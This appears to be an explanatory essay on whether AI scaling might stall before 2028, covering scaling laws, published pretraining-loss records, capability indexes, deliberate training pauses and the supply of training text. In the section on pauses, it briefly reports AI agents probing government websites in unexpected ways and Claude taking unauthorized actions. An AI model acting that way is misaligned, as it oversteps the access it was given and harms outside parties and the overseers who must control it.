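# Could AI scaling stall before 2028, and how would a stall change forecasts of jobs and social disruption?

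## What scaling is, and what would count as a stall

Scaling means improving an AI model by training it with more computing power and data. It has driven much of the progress since about 2020 in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have kept paying for bigger training runs because the results kept getting better, and many forecasts about jobs are based on the assumption that this will continue. If it stopped before 2028, some of those forecasts would need to change and others would hardly change, depending on what had stopped and why.

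### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.13 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 12%, and a loss of 1.88 means about 15%. Some developers call the same quantity log-perplexity.

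Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts it according to how its attempts score. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and RL as one of several ways of drawing them out. Pachocki grants that the distinction between the stages can be unclear. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It needs the same kind of chips as training, so the two compete for them.

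Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. In pretraining, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

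### The scaling law of 2022

With a fixed amount of compute, should a developer build a bigger model or train a smaller one on more text? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write next. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but they never reach zero.

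Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues, who published an earlier scaling law in 2020, had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with about the same compute as the older Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

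Now the example. The constants in the 2022 paper were somewhat off, so it uses the refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The size penalty comes to 0.160 and the data penalty to 0.153, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153, or about 2.131. Then multiply compute by ten, again and again, keeping 20 tokens per parameter:

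| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 32 billion | 632 billion | 2.025 | 0.106 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 0.070 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.909 | 0.046 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 0.031 |

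Each tenfold increase in compute yields about two thirds of the improvement that the previous one did. The last step in the table takes a thousand times as much extra compute as the first and yields less than a third of the improvement. These diminishing returns were in the formula from the start, including during years when models got dramatically better.

Both can be true because loss is not the same thing as capability. Pachocki expects that as loss nears its floor, smaller reductions in loss will accompany larger leaps in intelligence. Nothing in the scaling law would confirm or refute that expectation.

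### What later fits changed

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants did not fit them. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that the same team had used for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the 20-to-1 ratio held despite this.

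The estimate of the floor, E, is much less certain. For the trillion-parameter model in the last row of the table, the original 2022 formula, with its unrounded constants, predicts a loss of about 1.795. The refit, which uses largely the same experiments, puts the floor at 1.817, which would make that loss impossible. E also describes a particular body of text, not AI in general, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) got different constants when it fitted the formula to a different collection of web text.

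*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports this weakness. The formula fits the original runs well, but its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. Frontier models are far beyond those runs, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters, so the curve can't reliably predict when a stall would happen.

Developers have also moved away from the recipe of 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. The ratio also applies only to pretraining, not to RL.

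### Better methods count as extra compute

Training methods also improve. A common measure of this is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same result with the old method. One forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters during training, with a multiplier of about 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute times the gain from better methods, so a lab with three times the compute and methods four times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. A multiplier of ten moves a developer down one row in the table above with the same chips.

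Effective compute is more relevant than the number of chips, but less certain. Outsiders can roughly count chips, but the multiplier for better methods depends on which older method is used for comparison and which result is measured.

### Four curves that can go flat

People who say AI has stalled may be talking about inputs, loss, capability or effects on society. Any one of these can level off while the others keep changing.

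The inputs to scaling are compute, data and money. If a developer gets no new chips for a year but finds methods that make its existing compute ten times as effective, its loss falls even though its inputs stay flat.

A model's capabilities can improve while its pretraining loss barely changes, and this seems to have happened at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models reasoning at length before they answer, which does not lower pretraining loss.

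AI capabilities can disappoint even as the inputs to training grow. OpenAI used more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, than for its successor, GPT-5. Yet Josh You of the research group Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, 2025). This example covers only one model and one skill, so it doesn't establish a trend.

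AI's effects on society lag behind improvements in the models. For example, an insurer might have claims that a model could already handle in 2026, but sign a contract in 2027, reorganise the department in 2028 and stop hiring claims clerks in 2029. Those jobs would disappear on the same schedule even if models stopped improving at the end of 2026. In 2027, AI would have no visible effect on the insurer's staffing, however fast the models were improving.

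From here on, "stall" on its own means a lasting drop in the rate of capability improvement to a small fraction of its recent trend, excluding drops caused by a decision to pause.

### Scarce inputs or falling returns

Scaling could stall from scarce inputs, meaning developers cannot get more compute or data that would still help, or from falling returns, meaning they can get more but it no longer helps much. The mild decline in the table does not count as a stall from falling returns, which would take something worse, such as loss failing to fall as predicted, or loss falling as predicted while the models gain no new abilities.

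We can tell the two apart by watching a developer that does get ten times more compute. If its models pull ahead, the others were short of inputs.

In real cases, scarcity and falling returns can be hard to separate. When GPT-5 came out with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, many people saw it as proof that scaling had run into falling returns. Transformer gave a different explanation, based on an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for a single run. That would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them for inference and experiments. Besides this scarcity, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, which made one giant pretraining run a poor use of the chips OpenAI had. Money also links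 the two causes. If each step costs ten times as much as the last and improves performance less, companies will at some point be unwilling to pay for more compute even if it is available.

### Pauses by choice

A curve can also flatten because a company decides to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. In September it paused again after its AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates that pause from 20 September to 1 October.

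Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of a pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to work on security. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

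Counted only as lost time, a six-week pause would not distort the figures for 2027 much, because it is about 12% of a year. For pauses alone to push a year's progress below a quarter of trend, the leading developers would have to make no progress for more than nine months.

Timing is a bigger problem because capability rises in jumps, with each major release. A training run that starts six weeks late may produce a model in January 2028 that would otherwise have counted for 2027. If a company held back releases and then shipped them together, progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

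Some changes slow a lab a little but aren't counted as pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers.

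A company that was short of chips, or whose last training run had disappointed, would have an obvious reason to describe the delay as caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, rightly points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also notes that the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders have only the company's word for its length and the reasons for it.

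Larger deliberate pauses are possible. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. If they did, the loss curve might flatten at the agreed limit, and anyone unaware of the agreement could easily mistake that limit for the lowest loss that scaling can reach.

### A test for 31 December 2027

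The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one score for each model. It would count as a stall if the highest score of any publicly available model rose by less than a quarter of the gain the trend predicts between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, with both scores taken from the same edition of the index.

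In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so a gain of less than a quarter of that, 3.5 points, in a year would count as a stall. If the record of 174 that Epoch AI reported in November for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still stood at the end of 2026, a best score below 177.5 at the end of 2027 would be a stall. Progress at the trend rate would bring the best score to 188.

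Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as models that do not reason at length. A return to the older pace would leave a third to a half of the present rate. That would be a real slowdown but not a stall, so the line for a stall should be lower, at a quarter. Epoch AI's method, which fits several curves and checks how well each predicts data that was not used to fit it, is statistically better than subtracting one score from another, but it is much harder to agree on in advance.

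A gain of three or four points would still be disputed and would be weak evidence, because one late release could move it across the 3.5-point line. Pauses require a small correction. Taking six weeks out of the year, for example, lowers the line to 3.1 points. If the leading developers paused for half the year or more, it would be sensible to void the test.

Unreleased models make a stall harder to identify. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Mowshowitz argues that the change is clear only when internal models are included. If companies kept their best models unreleased throughout 2027, progress could appear to stall in the public record when it had not. The public record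 may still be the better guide for forecasting jobs, since most employers can use only the models on sale.

The index could also measure progress inaccurately. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the spacing of ECI points comes from modelling assumptions, so five points at the top need not represent the same amount of progress as five lower down. If the best models were close to the maximum score on the benchmarks, their scores would bunch together however much their abilities differed. The ECI can be checked against the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon kept growing quickly while the ECI stayed flat, a flaw in the index would be a more likely explanation than a stall. But the same paper warns that the two measures may share errors,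 so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Finally, the best score might stay flat while the price of reaching it fell sharply. This would count as a stall under the test, and capability would indeed have stalled. But an employer who could not afford the best model in 2026 and can in 2027 would still have gained access to a more capable model.

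## The plateau in pretraining from 2023 to 2025, and how it ended

Scaling has already appeared to stall once. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 until the end of 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed, and by late 2024 many people who follow the industry thought that scaling had reached its limit. Then in 2026 the loss began to drop quickly. During the plateau, outsiders had little evidence except press leaks and product launches. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published loss figures, so we can compare what people believed with what was happening.

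### The reports of late 2024

The Information reported that OpenAI had been training a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4, and that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's large model Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* compared these leaks with the companies' public releases. For about a year, the leading companies had released surprisingly good small and mid-sized models, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. Google had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier, and Anthropic had quietly removed its promise of Opus "later this year" from its website.

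The idea soon reached legal writers. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were drafting rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, when that approach might be "hitting a wall". Caputo was right that companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering, but the figures offer less clear evidence that pretraining was hitting a wall.

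Some people disputed it from the start. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well. It said that rather than release it, Anthropic used Opus internally to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's attempts during RL. The prices make this plausible. Understanding AI pointed out that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If Anthropic could get most of the new Opus's ability into a model that sold for a fifth of the price, it had little reason to sell Opus too.

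There was also a shortage of chips. Until 2024 the largest training clusters probably had about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for roughly 10^26 FLOP in a four-month run, or at most about five times what GPT-4 had used. Under the scaling law from the previous section, a fivefold increase in compute from the second-to-last row of the table there lowers the loss by only about 0.02. The companies had not yet been able to test whether a huge increase in scale would work.

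By then, AI labs also had a better use for their chips. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. In February 2025, it released GPT-4.5, which had been code-named Orion. GPT-4.5 was larger and more expensive than o1 but did worse on many tests of reasoning.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026. The test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. He also compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures for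 individual models. Together the two publications give this picture:

| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Best models of late 2026 | | below 0.8 | |

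A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.80 means about 45%. These losses are much lower than those in the scaling-law table because code is easier to predict than web text, so only changes within each table are meaningful.

The loss fell by 0.008 in the little over two years from GPT-4 to o3. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that OpenAI probably built all three on much the same pretrained model. If so, for much of that time OpenAI was releasing new models without new pretraining, and most of the plateau doesn't reflect failed attempts to lower the loss.

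GPT-4.5, the model people cited as proof that pretraining had hit a wall, is the exception. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's. That is about a third of the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so The Information's sources had described the size of the improvement fairly. But the larger run did lower the loss, consistent with the scaling law, which predicts shrinking gains. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore took more than a year to match GPT-4.5's loss in a mainstream product.

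### METR's two lines

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had published, joined at the date that gives the best fit, which was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's record covers 13 models, and METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

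The slow line averages over uneven years. Nearly all of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or from the one-off GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 to o3 the pace was only about 0.004 a year, so starting the line slightly later would make the speed-up closer to fortyfold than sevenfold. The fast line covers only about nine months, and a few releases determine its slope.

A scaling law alone would have implied the reverse, because when compute grows at a steady rate, diminishing returns make the yearly fall in loss smaller and smaller. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would then have had to grow 128-fold a year (2 to the seventh power), which is hard to believe. But if it had been growing by only 20% a year, because OpenAI was using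 its chips for other things, growth of less than fourfold a year would be enough. Much of the sevenfold figure may therefore reflect how little pretraining OpenAI had been shipping before.

### Delayed delivery, measurement error or AI researchers

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments and only in smaller part to automation. On this view, the plateau and the acceleration are parts of one trend in which some progress arrived late. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to a loss of 0.80 in late 2026 falls by just under 0.05 a year. OpenAI was well ahead of that line with GPT-4 and still slightly ahead with GPT-4.5, but it fell behind during 2025. At the end of that year the line stood at about 0.85, while GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's 0.91. The 2026 models have caught up. If this explanation is right, the loss should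 soon return to falling at roughly the long-run pace, because catching up provides only a one-time gain.

Pachocki dates OpenAI's breakthrough results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the fast rate, a little over a year at the long-run average and almost three years at the slow rate.

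The shape of the curve may also be partly an illusion, which Mowshowitz reports is a worry of the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he concedes that it's possible and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes every score a bit noisy, but noise alone would scatter the losses up and down. It would be unlikely to lower the loss of one release after another in the same year.

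A more specific worry is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. At GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token, the total loss on the file is 910. A model that used the new tokenizer and predicted the file equally well would have the same total, but its loss per token would be 0.958, which looks worse. GPT-4o's 0.904 per token would give a total of about 859, a real improvement of nearly 6%, even though the per-token figures differ by less than 1%. The 5% reduction in tokens is only an illustration, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company corrected for the change.

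If it did not, the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is partly an artifact of the switch. The switch does not explain the acceleration, which began almost two years later.

A bigger problem is that the test set is all code from one company. Models have improved enormously at programming since 2023, and developers have good reason to train on more and better code. That would lower the loss on OpenAI's code by more than the loss on, say, court judgments. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained on the public datasets of different years. It ranked them by multiple-choice tests instead of loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. The same objection applies to this chart, which spans four years of changing training data. OpenAI's models also write a growing share of OpenAI's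 code. If some of that code is in the test set, later models from the same family might predict it unusually well.

There is some evidence that low scores don't come mainly from leaks or family resemblance. Microsoft ran its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and far below GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI did not train MAI-2 Base. But this is only one result, from a company with close ties to OpenAI, and it provides no evidence about speed.

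AI help with research is the explanation that matters most for the future. If models speed up the improvement of models, there is no backlog to use up and the fast line could get steeper. Pachocki writes that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. METR goes further in its study of Anthropic, attributing most of the doubling in pace to AI, with a range that Mowshowitz gives as 1.3 to 3 times. AI help was probably not the main cause of the turn in OpenAI's loss, though it is a better explanation for the end of the curve. A model released in February 2026 reflects design decisions from 2025, when AI systems were much weaker researchers.

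More data could settle most of this. OpenAI still has the old models and could score all of them on several large collections of text in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text so that the tokenizer no longer matters. If the bend disappeared on ordinary prose, it was mostly an effect of training on code. If it remained, OpenAI could then publish the training compute of each model. A jump in compute around the bend would favour delayed delivery. If compute grew smoothly, better methods must have caused the bend, and only the company's own records could show how many of those methods came from AI. Compute may well not be the whole explanation, since Kaplan puts most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP.

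Failing all that, time will tell. A catch-up should fade during 2027, while a speed-up from AI research should not.

### Nobody knows where the floor is

There's a further difficulty in reading the curve, in either direction. OpenAI does not know how high the floor is for its own code.

Suppose that it is 0.50. Then GPT-4, at 0.91, had 0.41 of removable loss, and a model at 0.80 has 0.30, so all the work since 2023 has removed about a quarter of it. With a floor of 0.70, the removable part has gone from 0.21 to 0.10, and more than half is gone. The published record is the same in both cases. Yet if each tenfold increase in effective compute leaves two thirds of the removable loss, as in the scaling-law table, the high floor implies that OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew nearly 70-fold over the period, and the low one implies about 6-fold. (The exponent comes from models trained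 on other text, so these are rough.)

The floor also makes a future plateau harder to interpret. If the loss flattened at 0.72 in 2027, OpenAI might be close to the best possible prediction, or it might have stopped finding improvements while many remained. And if Pachocki is right that small reductions near the floor go with large gains in ability, models could be improving quickly even when the curve is nearly flat. His claim is convenient, since it would let almost any loss curve count as good news, and the only way to check it is to measure what the models can do.

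### Capability rose while loss stood still

Kaplan compared models' losses with their AECI scores. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 22 points, from 127 to 149, in 11 months. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its updated version (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

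Pretraining alone raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, a respectable gain. RL and longer reasoning had already added 15.5 points in o1 without changing the loss, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points even though o3's loss was higher. These results support the 2024 explanation that companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models. The Sonnet figures also fit SemiAnalysis's account of Anthropic, although they can't show whether Claude 3.5 Opus performed well.

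Kaplan's argument was about safety. He points out that if developers had agreed to stop at a certain loss, the limit would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and it might have pushed companies to rely even more on RL. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Anthropic had already said that it preferred to base limits on capability tests, so Kaplan had a position to defend, and the index he used is his own company's. But the gaps are far too large to depend on the details of the index.

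Epoch AI's public index shows the same timing. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came before the reports that scaling had ended. The best available models were therefore improving faster than they had in 2022 and 2023 while journalists were collecting evidence of a slowdown.

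The pace has held since. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, a gain of 20 points compared with a trend of about 14 points a year. Epoch AI revises all scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is clearly far too large to be a stall.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single rising straight line fitted the whole period best, which means there was no plateau either. Companies hadn't aimed their RL at tasks like these, so some of the speed-up elsewhere is probably specific to the kinds of work they trained for.

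Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses benchmark scores to forecast what AI will do in an office. It doesn't support the claim that progress stopped in 2024, because the length of real work tasks that AI could complete was still growing.

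### How to read the next flat stretch

Under the previous section's rule, progress slower than a quarter of the recent trend counts as a stall. The rule could also have been applied to the lowest loss among OpenAI's released models, instead of to a capability index. Loss fell by 0.08 in the roughly one year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a fall of less than 0.02 a year would have counted as a stall. The rule would have indicated a stall in the year after GPT-4, no stall when GPT-4.5 arrived, and a stall again in the year after that. Anyone who cut their forecasts for AI at the second stall would have done so just before the fastest fall in loss in the record.

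In late 2024, sceptics would have done better to ask whether anyone had trained a model with much more compute and failed to lower the loss. GPT-4.5, the one large run whose figures are now public, had lowered it. A flat loss in 2027 would be good evidence of falling returns only if a developer had used several times more effective compute and ended up clearly above the loss predicted from its earlier models. Otherwise, the loss may be flat only because the developer used its chips for something else.

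Even then, forecasters should judge whether progress has stalled by the capability index, since RL can raise it without gains from pretraining. The most worrying pattern would be a large pretraining run missing its predicted loss in the same year that RL stops raising scores. That combination did not occur between 2023 and 2025, when pretraining plateaued but RL was just getting started. If pretraining plateaus again, there may be no equally cheap substitute.

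The plateau lasted almost three years before it ended, so even if loss stayed flat for all of 2027, that would be much shorter than this plateau. One recovery doesn't guarantee another, though. OpenAI got out of this plateau with research and chips it had accumulated over years, and it could use them only because there was still enough good text and code to train on.

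## Training data: how much is left and what can replace it

Demand for training text is growing much faster than supply. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at about 3% a year and that of pretraining compute at about fourfold a year. Under the scaling law, a developer with more compute should use a bigger model and more text, so the text will eventually run short. Whether that happens before 2028 depends on which text counts as usable.

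### Which text counts

All the text on the internet, including private messages and posts behind a login, comes to roughly 3,100 trillion tokens. Search engines index about 510 trillion of those. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that is the source for most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion. These figures come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024), which later work on the subject usually cites.

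Much of that text isn't worth training on. Web pages are full of spam, menus and copies of other pages, and a model usually performs better when trained on a filtered selection than on all the text.

A developer may also have no right to use the text. Most public web pages are under copyright. In the United States, whether training on them without permission is legal depends on fair use, and in the European Union a 2019 directive lets owners opt out of commercial text mining. The 510 trillion tokens include text regardless of its legal status.

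### From web pages to a date

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index, their stand-in for the public web, has 250 billion pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which varies each input within its plausible range, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, but the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

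They then made two adjustments. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates without making their models worse. That leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Models can also learn from rereading text, so they multiplied the stock by three to five. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the result at about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

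The well-known figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from counting roughly 100 trillion tokens of decent text about three times, to allow for training on the same text repeatedly. Increasing the figure to account for repetition would therefore count repetition twice.

The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The team averaged this trend with a projection based on compute and got a median date of 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

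Because demand for training text grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock only slightly changes when it would run out. If courts and website owners put half of the text off limits, it would run out about ten months sooner, and if they put 90% off limits, a little over two and a half years sooner. A court might instead order developers to pay for text, which would make data more expensive but not scarcer.

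### How the forecast has held up

An earlier forecast by the same group was wrong. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, assuming that about half of it had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. They also showed that repeating text in training did little harm, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

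The 2024 forecast is harder to judge, because the companies with the best models don't publish the size of their datasets. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would give 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. In 2025, Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and Meta 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, well ahead of the trend. But Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing, about half the trend's figure for 2026. All of these datasets are less than half the size of the total stock of decent public text, which is roughly 100 trillion tokens.

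Researchers nevertheless often write as if the shortage had arrived. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) states that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 forecast as if its date were 2026, which was only the early end of its range. People who work on training with little data have some reason to stress how little there is. According to The Transcript Desk's interview summary, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher discussed why the data wall "has not fully arrived", though his employer has an interest in saying so.

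They may not really disagree. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and less common languages, where developers can run out of good text long before they use up the rest of the web.

### What a developer can do with the same text

A developer with no new text can still make the model bigger, but this shrinks only the size penalty in the scaling law. With 300 trillion tokens and the refitted constants from the first section, the text penalty is about 0.011, and the size penalty for a model with the recommended 15 trillion parameters is about 0.013. Making the model larger can remove at most the 0.013, and the text penalty remains. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the total gain is worth up to two further tenfold increases in compute, after which progress levels off. A model that large would be very expensive to run.

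The developer can also train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, has a formula for what this is worth:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes over them, so R is 3 for a model that reads everything four times. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R\* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and the team's experiments put it at 15.39. For 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

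| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 152 trillion |
| No limit | | 164 trillion |

Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The benefit shrinks with more repetition. Forty passes over 10 trillion tokens means processing 400 trillion tokens for the benefit of 152 trillion, and the fortieth pass adds only about 8% as much as a pass over new text.

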